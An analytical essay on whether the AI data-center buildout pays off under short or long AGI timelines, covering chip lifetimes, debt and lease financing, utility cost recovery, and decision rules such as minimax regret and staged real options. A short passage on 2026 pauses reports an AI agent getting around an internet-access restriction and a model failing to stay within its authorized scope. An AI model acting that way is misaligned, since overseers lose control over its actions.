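The dispute is partly about what "useful" means. Brightman counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and financing. That is the right test for someone deciding whether to buy the chip, but an owner who has already paid for it should keep running it as long as it earns more than it costs to run. A chip could therefore fail Brightman's test after three years and still be running after seven. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity costs about $530 million a year, so a campus that once earned $10 billion a year could lose 90% of its revenue and still pay its electricity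 bill.

Scarce electricity can shorten the useful lives of AI chips. If a site can't get more power, its owner can install new chips only by removing old ones. The old chips are then worth keeping only if they earn more than the new ones would after subtracting the new chips' purchase price, which is much harder than earning enough to cover their own electricity bill.

Rental prices show what customers will pay for older chips such as the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025) reports that an index of the H100's hourly rental price fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. A different index, for one-year rentals, then rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand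 for Anthropic's models and for open models, and to AI developers spending newly raised money. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* reports that several providers were still raising their H100 list prices in October 2026.

Chips from before 2020 have done worse. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compares median rental prices in October 2024 and November 2026. The median for chips from 2020–2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The medians cover whatever providers list each month, so they can also move when the mix of chips changes. These prices are hard to reconcile with the claim that chips become worthless after three years, but they come from a period of severe shortage.

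Oracle's experience is mixed evidence on whether older chips hold their value. It said in September that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at 20% above the original price. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had let its rental from Oracle lapse because the older Nvidia chips no longer met its specifications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Microsoft Pulls The Plug On Oracle AI Rental* (2026).

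The argument for longer chip lives is that old chips can move to easier work. SiliconANGLE expects chips to run AI agents and other applications after they are no longer used to train models, and expects the large cloud companies to settle on a chip life of about five years. This longer use depends on customers having enough of the easier work. If AGI is late and demand is lower than expected, owners would face lower prices and shorter chip lives at the same time, so a planner who estimates the two risks separately will underestimate the loss.

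### How much of the buildout needs AGI

In October 2025, David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that "Nothing short of AGI will be enough to justify the investments now being proposed". He was discussing proposals for 100 or even 250 gigawatts. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were increasingly trying to sell AI that already worked, but that only a belief in AGI could explain the scale of spending by Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips.

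Cahn found this spending surprising because AI progress seemed to be slowing and prominent researchers were moving their AGI forecasts later. He also considered the argument that compute is worth stockpiling whether or not AGI arrives, but thought it weak because chips lose value quickly.

His evidence is weaker now than when he wrote. He put Anthropic's revenue run rate at over $5 billion, and a year later it was about $81 billion. METR's measurements of AI progress don't show a slowdown either. But he is right about stockpiling, since nobody can buy chips in 2027 and save them for 2045.

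According to CNA, Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the AI industry would need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return on the buildout. Revenue would have to grow by roughly 80% a year from a starting point of about $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together. At 60% a year, it would reach about $1.7 trillion in six years, or 45% of the target. At 40%, it would reach about $750 billion, or 20%.

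It is less clear whether the industry would need AGI to earn $3.7 trillion. That is about 7% of what workers worldwide earn, and AI might bring in that much by making many of them much more productive, without replacing them. Spread over 183 gigawatts, it comes to about $20 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's October run rate was already about $16 billion for each gigawatt it expected to have in 2026. The industry would have to earn slightly more per gigawatt than Anthropic, on about 37 times as much capacity, even though prices would probably fall as supply grew.

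The technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks AI can justify the spending by changing advertising, search and software. He says in Milmo's *‘We could hit a wall’* that people can think generative AI is important without believing in AGI, and compares the spending with the $600 billion a year that goes into oil and gas extraction. Five technology companies will spend more than that in 2026. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Milmo that progress would probably continue, but that an unexpected obstacle could cause a financial crash.

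Supporters of the buildout also point to contracts customers have already signed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's new chips and data centers. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before most of Anthropic's growth, which has since made the loans look safer. A long contract reassures a lender about one tenant, but it doesn't create demand from AI's end users. Applied Digital, a data center developer, had $36.2 billion in initial contracted revenue but collected only $99.8 million in base rent from AI data centers in its 2026 fiscal year, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Data Center Delays Raise New Questions For ORCL, BE And APLD*. Collecting the rest depends on finishing the buildings and on tenants still being able to pay.

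Existing demand therefore seems enough to justify many of the sites opening in the next year or two, but those proposed for the early 2030s need either AGI or several more years of extraordinary growth.

### Who loses the money

When a company pays for a campus with its own cash, its shareholders bear the loss if the campus fails. But capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 38% of their operating cash flow in 2020 to nearly 69% in 2025, and will reach 113% in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). Alphabet and Microsoft will still spend slightly less cash than their operations bring in, while Amazon will spend 36% more and Oracle 138% more.

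Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how outside financing changes who bears the risk. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, an investment firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, or about 90% of the project's value. Meta will rent the campus from 2029 under five consecutive four-year leases and can give up some or all of it each time a lease ends.

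Meta guaranteed the campus a minimum value to persuade lenders to accept such short leases. If Meta leaves and the campus sells for less, it pays the difference. Doble, who works in commercial real estate, says the guarantee covers the first 16 years, has a cap and shrinks over time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta gives up on AGI and leaves in 2037, when the guaranteed value is $18 billion. If the campus sells for $10 billion, Meta owes the $8 billion difference. If Meta's payment is capped at $6 billion, investors are $2 billion short of the guaranteed value. Meta pays for the right to leave every four years through higher rent, because the interest rate on the venture's debt is at least a percentage point higher than Meta would have paid to borrow the money itself. The arrangement also keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet. Moody's, a credit rating agency, found that the large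 cloud companies had about $970 billion in lease commitments, of which $660 billion didn't appear on their balance sheets.

Investors are now lending against chips as well. According to Epoch AI, a company created for the purpose is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stopped paying, the company could sell the chips and use the proceeds to repay senior lenders first, who will have provided $30 billion. Broadcom, a supplier that benefits from the deal, would cover up to $29 billion of any remaining shortfall. Junior lenders, with $4.5 billion at stake, have no such protection and charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the senior debt.

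A five-year lease roughly matches the life of a chip, so these lenders don't depend on demand for the chips in 2035. But a building can outlast its lease. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites meant for Anthropic, the first lease lasts ten years, with options to extend it. If the tenant leaves then, the owner has to find another use for a building with about half its life left.

Guarantees from suppliers may also be weakest when lenders most need them. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until early 2032, according to Chicago Booth. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia would have to pay for that capacity while its own chip sales were falling, and Broadcom could face the same problem.

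Some of these risks have moved to investors with no particular view about AGI. Pension funds, infrastructure investors and property trusts increasingly hold claims on AI sites, according to Columbia Business School. Some buy securitized debt, which gives them a share of bundled payments such as data center rent. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that a lender who plans to sell a loan has less reason to check it carefully. He adds that most data center debt is bank loans and private credit, about which little is public. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reports that large bond sales have postponed when many borrowers must refinance, but that chips still lose value faster than their leases run down.

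Prices already reflect some of this risk. In late July 2026, the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied roughly a 50% chance of default within five years, according to IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*. That figure is probably higher than the chance traders expect, because the cost of insurance includes a premium for bearing risk.

Lenders can lose money even when demand is strong. In September, Oracle warned the developer of Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus whose gas supply is running late, that power delays might prevent it from meeting its obligations. Oracle gave the warning under a contract provision called force majeure, according to Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), and later said that the notice didn't in itself establish a delay. Soha's *Siêu dự án trí tuệ nhân tạo Stargate*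 reports that about $18 billion of the project's loans were trading at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar.

### Why other electricity customers could pay

A utility usually recovers the cost of a power plant or transmission line through its customers' bills over several decades. If it builds for a data center that later closes, regulators may let it collect the remaining cost from its other customers.

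Suppose a utility spends $2 billion to supply a one-gigawatt campus and plans to recover the money evenly over 28 years, ignoring interest. If the campus closes after four years, about $1.7 billion is still unpaid. Divided among a million households, that is about $1,700 each. The households would pay less if another large customer took over the power. The utility could find one easily during a power shortage, but would struggle to if AI demand had fallen everywhere.

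Special tariffs for large users move some of this risk back to the data center. For contracts signed from January 2027, Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, according to Rystad Energy. In the example, a campus that closed after four years would still owe ten years of payments, or about $710 million. The collateral would help the utility collect if the owner went bankrupt. Other customers would still bear the risk for the other $1 billion, which falls after the commitment ends.

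Similar rules apply in states that together have over half of planned US capacity, and pending or promised rules would raise that share to about three quarters. Henderson reports in *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* that Nevada's governor ordered the state in September to ask data centers to cover their energy and water costs.

The collateral required in Virginia for a one-gigawatt campus could reach $1.5 billion, less than 4% of the $41 billion cost. A cloud company with customers waiting can afford that, but a developer with only a land option and no tenant yet may not be able to. The 14-year commitment is harder for anyone counting on AGI soon, because it lasts through nearly three sets of chips and the company owes the money even if AGI is late.

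### Railways and fiber

The US spent 2.24% of GDP a year on railways between 1870 and 1890, according to Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption*. CNA puts spending on the interstate highways and the telecommunications boom that began in the mid-1990s at a bit more than 1% of GDP each, compared with 3.6% for AI.

Railways and fiber are popular comparisons for AI infrastructure because both attracted too much money but proved useful. Railway overinvestment contributed to financial panics in 1873, 1893 and 1896, but the railways carried settlers west and crops east. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* points out that the technology bust after 2000 was a catastrophe for American business investment and employment but left behind a fiber network that people still use. By this reasoning, investors who built too early for AGI would lose money, while everyone else would get cheap computing.

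The comparison with railways and fiber doesn't hold for most of the spending on AI. Companies depreciated railway tracks and steel mills over 40 to 45 years, according to Brightman, and much of the fiber laid in the 1990s could be left unused until demand caught up. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of a campus's cost, and if AGI arrived in 2045, that equipment would be obsolete long before then. Only the building and power infrastructure would last. If they make up the remaining third of all AI spending, they account for about 1.2% of GDP a year. The US is therefore spending a larger share of GDP on AI than it spent on railways, but only about half as large a share on long-lived assets.

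Prices could recover sooner after an AI bust than after a railway bust, provided the owners of the data centers stayed in business until then. Surplus chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, whereas surplus railway lines could keep competing for freight for decades.

### When AGI is near but companies can't use it

A campus can also lose money if developers, regulators or voters stop AI from being used. OpenAI had several such interruptions in 2026. In August, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. In September, after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access, it announced a much broader pause of its most capable models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in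 internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

A two-week pause costs little if the chips can serve customers in the meantime. Even a gigawatt of idle chips would lose only about $215 million of value over the pause. A long delay in selling AGI would cost far more. In the original campus example, releasing AGI two years late would cut the gain from $63 billion to $17 billion, the same as if AGI had arrived two years later. If the release came after the chips retired, the campus would lose $6 billion.

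The builder's decision therefore depends on the chance that customers can use AGI while the chips are running. If builders see a 16% chance of AGI by the end of year two, but a 50% chance that someone will block its use until the chips retire, they have an 8% chance of the large gain, which is below the 9% needed to break even.

Limits on new sites work differently because they reduce the supply of compute. In Texas, the environmental regulator stopped issuing data center permits in September 2026 and resumed on November 17. The grid operator paused approvals of new large connections in August and has not resumed them. Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor on January 19, has promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature protects residents, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). The governors or governors-elect of nine states, which together have 41% of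 planned US capacity, support a pause, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026).

Much less than 41% is likely to be late. Most pauses affect only projects that still need approval, and companies have already started building about half of the capacity planned for 2027–28. Rystad Energy estimates that a Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts. If such pauses lasted another year, they would delay more than 10 gigawatts, most of which would still open by the end of 2030. Ordinary construction delays will postpone nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects in 2027–28, far more than the pauses will.

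Investors reacted more strongly at first. Zeitlin reports in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* that CoreWeave's shares fell by almost 19% and Oracle's by 9% in the days after the election. Texas has about 25 gigawatts under construction and another 4.6 gigawatts with permits, compared with 90 gigawatts that developers have only announced or submitted for grid studies. If the moratorium applies only to new permits, the owners of the first 30 gigawatts could benefit from less competition. Companies that have already bought chips for sites without permits would be worst off.

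## Weighing one plan across short and long timelines

A company loses money if it builds a great deal and AGI comes late, and misses the most valuable years if it builds little and AGI comes early. A planner can build for one date or compare plans across all the dates that seem possible.

Toby Ord argues for the second approach in his essay for Forethought. He wants planners to consider every date that experts find credible, rather than choosing the most convenient one. He also warns against waiting for certainty, because he expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI has almost arrived. By then, people would have time only for crude, hurried responses, and a data center with a three-year lead time would come too late to help.

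In the 2026 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord develops his comparison with a town near a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, and others expect one in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan because it couldn't finish any defenses before an early eruption. But if it prepares only to evacuate and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have spent building earthworks to divert the lava.

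### Three plans and three arrival dates

Suppose a company is choosing between three plans. In a crash build, it orders everything now. In a steady build, it expands only as fast as demand from ordinary customers grows. In a staged build, it starts small and pays for the ability to expand quickly. AGI may arrive early (within about five years), late (after about twelve) or in between. The table shows each plan's profit in billions of dollars, compared with building nothing. All the profits and probabilities are invented. The probabilities of early, middle and late arrival are 25%, 35% and 40% in the slower forecast, and 50%, 30% and 20% in the faster one.

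| Plan | Early AGI | Middle | Late AGI | Average under the slower forecast | Average under the faster forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash build | 60 | 10 | −40 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Steady build | 15 | 20 | 5 | 12.75 | 14.5 |
| Staged build | 40 | 18 | −8 | 13.1 | 23.8 |

Each average weights the three profits by their probabilities. For the staged build under the slower forecast, the sum is

0.25 × 40 + 0.35 × 18 − 0.40 × 8 = 13.1

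The staged build has the highest average under the slower forecast and close to the highest under the faster one, even though it isn't the best plan for any single AGI date. A company that planned for one date would choose the crash build if that date was early and the steady build otherwise.

The staged build leads only narrowly under the slower forecast, though. If it lost $9 billion instead of $8 billion when AGI came late, the steady build would have the higher average. The crash build's lead under the faster forecast is also small, at $1.2 billion. The company can be much more confident about avoiding the crash build under the slower forecast, because it trails the other two plans by more than $10 billion.

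### Hedging against early arrival and betting on it

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society should hedge much more. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge heavily, and he worries that some have gone further and are betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, because nobody can easily see everything they are working on.

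The three plans show how hedging can turn into betting. With Ord's probabilities for early, middle and late AGI arrival (about 20%, 30% and 50%), the steady build gains $11.5 billion on average, the staged build gains $9.4 billion and the crash build loses $5 billion.

Switching from the steady build to the staged build costs $2.1 billion on average and adds $25 billion to the profit if AGI comes early, so it works like insurance. Switching from the staged build to the crash build is a bet, because it costs another $14.4 billion on average, adds only $20 billion more to the profit if AGI comes early, and raises the loss if AGI comes late from $8 billion to $40 billion.

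Ord also describes how different the world could be by 2035. Today's leading AI companies may have fallen behind, perhaps because a bubble burst. China may have built a strong chip industry of its own or invaded Taiwan, and voters may want much stricter regulation. He concludes that people who take long timelines seriously should be less enthusiastic about plans that depend on the details of today's world. Builders therefore have reason to be wary of a campus that would struggle to find another tenant if one AI developer failed.

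### Probability times leverage

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. A plan's overall value is then

value = sum over timelines of (probability of the timeline × leverage on that timeline)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance of early AGI and expects to be able to do twice as much good in that case as in any other. Early AGI gets a weight of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and everything else gets 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Early AGI has 40% of the total weight, so it should get 40% of the person's attention rather than 25%.

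The profits in the table of three plans already measure leverage in dollars. A company that gave early AGI extra weight because it is so profitable would count that advantage twice. To justify the extra weight, it would need another reason, such as a public benefit that its profits leave out.

Ryan Greenblatt argued for giving short timelines extra weight in a comment on Ord's essay, and 80,000 Hours asked Ord about the comment. Greenblatt gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also thinks work aimed at short timelines has more leverage, because few people are doing it, the danger is greater if AGI arrives soon, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. If AGI turns out to be further away, he expects most of this work to remain useful.

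Ord agrees with nearly all of this but thinks it applies to some people more than others. A researcher already doing valuable safety work should probably focus on the near future. Someone with a good chance of reaching a senior government job by 2035 may do better to stay on that path.

Forethought's note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and calls these short, medium and long timelines. According to the note, short timelines are neglected and carry a higher risk that AI takes over, but longer timelines give people more time to gather resources and understand the problem. For example, the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would be about two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

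The note adds that preventing an AI takeover does more good if the world is likely to go well afterward. Two people at Forethought separately estimated the chance of avoiding four other kinds of failure, such as a handful of people seizing nearly all the world's resources. For 2027, one of them calculated

0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21

and got 0.27 for 2035, which makes preventing a takeover worth 29% more in 2035. The other person's figures make it worth 54% more. If the two dates are equally likely, someone should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by 29–54% more in that case. If 2035 is twice as likely, they would need to reduce it by about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much.

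Forethought concludes that researchers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage on short timelines. Funders may have more leverage on timelines closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a hurry. Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the world after AGI, rather than to prevent a takeover, focus on timelines of more than ten years.

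These numbers are weak evidence. Forethought describes the note as rough and says that estimates made on a different day could have favored short timelines. The note also seems to contain an arithmetic error, because one person's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the published 0.14. The note is more convincing when it makes the more modest claim that neglect and danger aren't enough to establish that short timelines have the most leverage.

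### From careers and grants to construction

Greenblatt's point about transfer is the hardest to apply to construction. If AGI arrives in 2040, a researcher who prepared for 2028 keeps most of what they learned, but a company that bought chips for 2028 keeps much less of their value. This is why the crash build loses so much when AGI is late.

Neglect matters when choosing what to build because compute earns more when it is scarce. Ordinary data centers are hardly neglected, since four companies are spending over $700 billion in a year. High-security sites are a better candidate because few organizations are working on them.

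The argument that near-term plans are more concrete applies well to infrastructure. A builder can find out what a rack of chips will need in 2027 and which customers will want it, but can only guess at both for 2040. This is a reason to commit to chips late and to design buildings that can house different equipment.

Growth over time helps suppliers more than it helps the owner of a single campus. A manufacturer that expands its turbine factory or a utility that trains more engineers can build faster in every later year. Someone who expects AGI in the 2030s therefore has a reason to invest in the capacity to build, even before investing in more data centers.

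Ord's case for tolerating slow projects applies less well to data centers. In the interview, he points out that a 20% chance of finishing too late hardly matters if a slow project would do ten times as much good as a quick one. A new research field or social movement can grow that much, but few data centers have an expected return ten times that of the alternative.

Ord cares most about how a whole community divides its efforts, so one person can specialize in short timelines while another prepares for long ones. Governments and large investors can spread their money across timelines in the same way. But a company that guesses the date wrong can't repay its lenders with the profits of a competitor that guessed right. Sarma and colleagues say the main question for investors is whether the investment system as a whole is exposed to a wide enough range of timelines. It wouldn't be if most builders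 planned for the same few years and borrowed from the same lenders.

### Minimax regret

All these averages require probabilities. A company that doesn't trust anyone's forecast could instead choose the plan with the best worst outcome, a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald had studied. It would choose the steady build, which earns at least $5 billion whatever happens. Leonard Savage, another statistician, considered this rule far too pessimistic. In *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), he proposed comparing each plan with the best plan for the same circumstances:

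regret = profit of the best plan for that date − profit of the chosen plan

A plan's regret is how much less it earns than the best plan for the same timeline. If AGI comes early, for example, the best plan earns $60 billion and the steady build earns $15 billion, so the steady build's regret is $45 billion. The minimax regret rule selects the plan whose largest regret across the timelines is smallest.

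| Plan | Regret if early | Regret if middle | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash build | 0 | 10 | 45 | 45 |
| Steady build | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Staged build | 20 | 2 | 13 | 20 |

The rule picks the staged build. It gives the $45 billion that a cautious company fails to earn the same weight as the $45 billion by which a reckless one falls short when AGI is late. This makes the rule less conservative than Wald's, but a company with limited cash may not want to weigh the two equally. The crash build's regret includes an actual loss of $40 billion, which could bankrupt the company, while the steady build makes a profit on every date.

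Ignoring probabilities can also be expensive. Suppose the company has good reason to put the chance of early AGI at 2%, the middle dates at 48% and late ones at 50%. Under the rule, it would still choose the staged build, which now averages $5.4 billion, compared with $12.4 billion for the steady build. The company would be giving up $7 billion on average to protect itself against something very unlikely.

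The choice can also depend on plans the company would never adopt. Suppose it could bet against AI companies' shares, losing $60 billion if AGI came early, breaking even on the middle dates and gaining $40 billion if AGI came late. The bet is the worst of the four plans by this rule, with a largest regret of $120 billion. But it raises the best result for late AGI from $5 billion to $40 billion, which increases the staged build's largest regret to $48 billion. The steady build's largest regret stays at $45 billion, so the company would now choose the steady build, although neither plan has changed.

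### Ord's objection to minimizing regret

Ord thinks fear of regret leads people to avoid slow projects. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagines spending three and a half years on a book, only for transformative AI to arrive while the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel terrible. But he says no textbook on rationality tells people to base decisions on whether they might "feel like a chump". He thinks they should compare how much good each project would do on average.

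He is talking about regret as a feeling, which Savage's rule doesn't measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a book does 10 units of good only if it appears before AI arrives, while a quick project does 1 unit either way. If AI arrives first, the author regrets the book by 1 unit. If it doesn't, the author regrets the quick project by 9. Savage's rule therefore picks the book. Ord's average does too, since at a 20% chance of early arrival the book averages 8 units and the quick project 1. The people Ord criticizes consider only one of the two regrets.

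Ord's approach and Savage's conflict in the example where early AGI has a 2% chance. If the company can trust that figure, Ord's approach is better, because the company has no good reason to ignore information about what is likely.

A company may have little reason to trust any particular figure. Forecasters differ by decades, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates substantially after a single assessment of one company. A company that can't tell whether the slower or the faster forecast is right can compare how far each plan could fall behind the best average under either forecast. The crash build falls $10.6 billion behind under the slower forecast, and the steady build falls $10.5 billion behind under the faster one. The staged build falls at most $1.2 billion behind under either. This test still uses each forecast's probabilities, but the company doesn't have to decide which forecast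 to believe.

Ord could answer that the company should give each forecast a probability too. At even odds, the staged build averages about $18.5 billion and the other two under $14 billion each, so his method also favors the staged build. The two approaches will often lead to the same choice when the forecasts are far apart. Comparing regret is most useful when the company can't say how much to trust each forecast, or when it wants to know how much it could lose by trusting the wrong one.

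### Robust decision making

In RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed a broader method, called robust decision making, for decisions in which experts can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts look for a plan that performs reasonably well across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it isn't the best plan for any of them. They use a computer to try each plan in many futures, often measuring its performance by regret. They then look for the conditions in which a promising plan fails, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again.

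The company can do a small version of this with the three plans by varying the chance of early AGI and dividing the remaining probability between middle and late arrival in the same proportions as the slower forecast. The steady build then has the highest average if the chance of early AGI is below 24%, the staged build if it is between 24% and 51%, and the crash build if it is above 51%. With the faster forecast's proportions, the staged build has the highest average between 20% and 47%.

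The staged build is best whether the chance is 30% or 40%, so the company doesn't need to know which is right. But its choice does depend on which forecasters it believes. Ord's 20% favors the steady build, while the AI Futures Project's much earlier dates would probably favor the crash build.

The staged build's $40 billion profit from early AGI depends on expanding in time. If manufacturers had already sold all their turbines and chips, the staged build might earn only $15 billion, the same as the steady build, and it would earn less than the steady build on the middle and late dates. Even a small shortfall matters under the slower forecast, because the staged build needs to earn at least $38.6 billion from early AGI to match the steady build's average.

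The company could reserve equipment in advance and recalculate with that cost included. The main advantage of robust decision making over a fixed rule such as minimax regret is that it helps a company find a better plan this way, rather than only ranking the plans it already has. But analysts still choose which futures to test, so they can miss flaws that would appear only in futures they didn't consider.

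### RAND's principles for planning under uncertainty

In their 2026 RAND report on AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, without settling on one date or waiting for agreement on the probabilities. Defense planners already do this when they prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be very serious, even if many of them think it unlikely.

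The report considers the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. If AGI came in the early 2030s and nobody was ready, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it came in 2050, a government that had prepared early would still have gained skilled staff and better ways to test AI. But the report warns that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending. Money spent on preparation isn't available for present problems, and badly designed rules can protect large companies from competition and prevent inventions, though nobody can count how many.

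Sarma and colleagues draw four principles from this:

- Treat the move toward earlier forecasts as real evidence, though not as proof that AGI is imminent.
- Accept that experts may keep disagreeing until events settle the question.
- Give priority to investments that are useful on every timeline, such as technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems.
- Match the timing of each response to the kind of problem it addresses.

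Under the fourth principle, security measures should respond to AI capabilities even before companies sell them, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Governments can wait for observed job losses before helping workers, but they need to build retraining programs and set aside money beforehand. Support for research and infrastructure should continue whatever people believe about AGI, because stopping and restarting projects that take years is costly.

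The advice on infrastructure makes sense for transmission lines and for training technicians, which would be useful on any timeline. It is less helpful to a company deciding how many chips to order. The steady build and the crash build both count as continued investment, yet their profits differ by $45 billion whether AGI comes early or late. A government that followed this advice would still have to decide how much to support and which assets to favor.

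Sarma and colleagues concede that under the shortest credible timelines, many of these preparations may not be ready in time and most of their proposals for better forecasting research wouldn't matter. They therefore advise prioritizing whatever people can finish quickly.

Planners who take early AGI seriously need some measures that work within months, alongside slower ones. For a company that needs compute, the quick measure may be to rent an existing site, as Anthropic did in 2026.

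## Building in stages, with options and exits

The staged build did well in the comparison of three plans because the company could learn more before spending most of its money. It is a conditional plan, in which the company decides in advance how it will act on what it later observes. A company might buy land this year, see next year whether customers are signing contracts, and then build a data center if they are or sell the land if they aren't.

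Planners can draw such a plan as a decision tree. The company acts, observes what happens and acts again, with a separate branch for each possible observation. To find the best plan, the planner chooses the best action on each final branch, then works back to the first decision.

The first step often buys a real option on a later investment, as in the staged expansion that Epoch AI predicts. Examples of such options include land with a grid connection and a data center that can be upgraded to high security.

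### Why waiting can be worth money

In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) imagine a government that wants to dig a canal through Everglades National Park. Digging would damage the park permanently, but the government could reverse a decision to postpone at any time. It should therefore dig only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

McDonald and Siegel calculate this margin for a project that costs F and whose benefits have a present value of V, which fluctuates unpredictably. If the opportunity never expires, the investor should wait until

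V = F × b/(b − 1)

where b is the solution above 1 to

½σ²b(b − 1) + αb = r

Here σ measures how much V fluctuates in a year, α is its expected growth rate and r is the discount rate. In one of their cases, σ is about 14%, α is zero and r is 2%. Then b is 2, so the investor should wait until the benefits are worth twice the cost. A project whose benefits equal its cost has a net present value of zero if built now, but the right to build it later is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost.

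*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simpler example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10% discount rate, building now is worth $300 on average. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it has a 50% chance of an $850 gain, and that chance is worth $386 today. Waiting is better by $86, even though building now would be profitable on average.

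The firm gains by waiting only because it can't resell the factory for what it cost and expects to learn something useful by next year. Waiting also means losing a year of sales, so if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once. Pindyck later developed these ideas with Avinash Dixit in a 1994 book, which economists still cite for the general rule that uncertainty is a reason to delay irreversible investments.

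### A data center in two stages

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data center costs $100 million to build now. It has a 40% chance of bringing in $220 million, perhaps because AGI arrives soon after it opens. Otherwise it brings in $30 million. On average it is worth

0.4 × 220 + 0.6 × 30 − 100 = $6 million

The company could instead pay $15 million now for land, permits and a grid connection, and wait to see which outcome is coming. After good news, it pays another $95 million to build. The delay lowers its receipts to $200 million. After bad news, it builds nothing. This plan is worth

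0.4 × (200 − 95) − 15 = $27 million

| Plan | Profit after good news (40%) | Profit after bad news (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $120 million | −$70 million | $6 million |
| Build in two stages | $90 million | −$15 million | $27 million |

The staged plan earns $30 million less after good news and loses $55 million less after bad news. Its average payoff is higher as long as the company would still receive more than $147.5 million from the delayed project.

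The better choice also depends on the probability of good news. At 20%, building now has an expected loss of $32 million, while the staged plan has an expected gain of $6 million. The staged plan is the best choice between about 14% and 65%. Above that range, building at once is better, and below it, even the land isn't worth buying. Two companies that disagree about whether AGI is likely could therefore both be right to buy the same land and wait.

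### When it is better to commit early

The example assumes that the news is always right. Suppose instead that it is right 80% of the time, whichever outcome is coming. The company will sometimes build a data center that nobody needs and sometimes abandon one that would have succeeded. The staged plan is then worth only $10.8 million. If the news is right less than about 74% of the time, the company is better off building now.

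The second stage may also cost more than the company expected. If every company with land gets the same good news, they will all order chips and hire electricians at once. Staging remains better only if the cost of the second stage stays below $147.5 million, about 55% more than planned. (This matches the earlier threshold by coincidence.)

Companies that expand together also compete for the same customers. *AI for AI* (2026) models investment in power for AI data centers when demand is uncertain and new supply lowers the price existing supply earns. In the model, investment is worthwhile mainly when supply is low and demand is high. Even an owner of very valuable power plants may therefore have no reason to build another, and should judge each stage by the value it would add.

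A rival could also take the market while the company waits. If the company would then give up its plan, building in stages is better only when the chance of losing the market to a rival after good news is below 50%.

These problems can reinforce one another. Suppose the news is right 90% of the time, the second stage costs $110 million, and there is a one-in-four chance that a rival takes the market. Any one of these changes alone would leave the staged plan worth at least $16 million, but all three together reduce its value to $5.7 million, slightly less than building now is worth.

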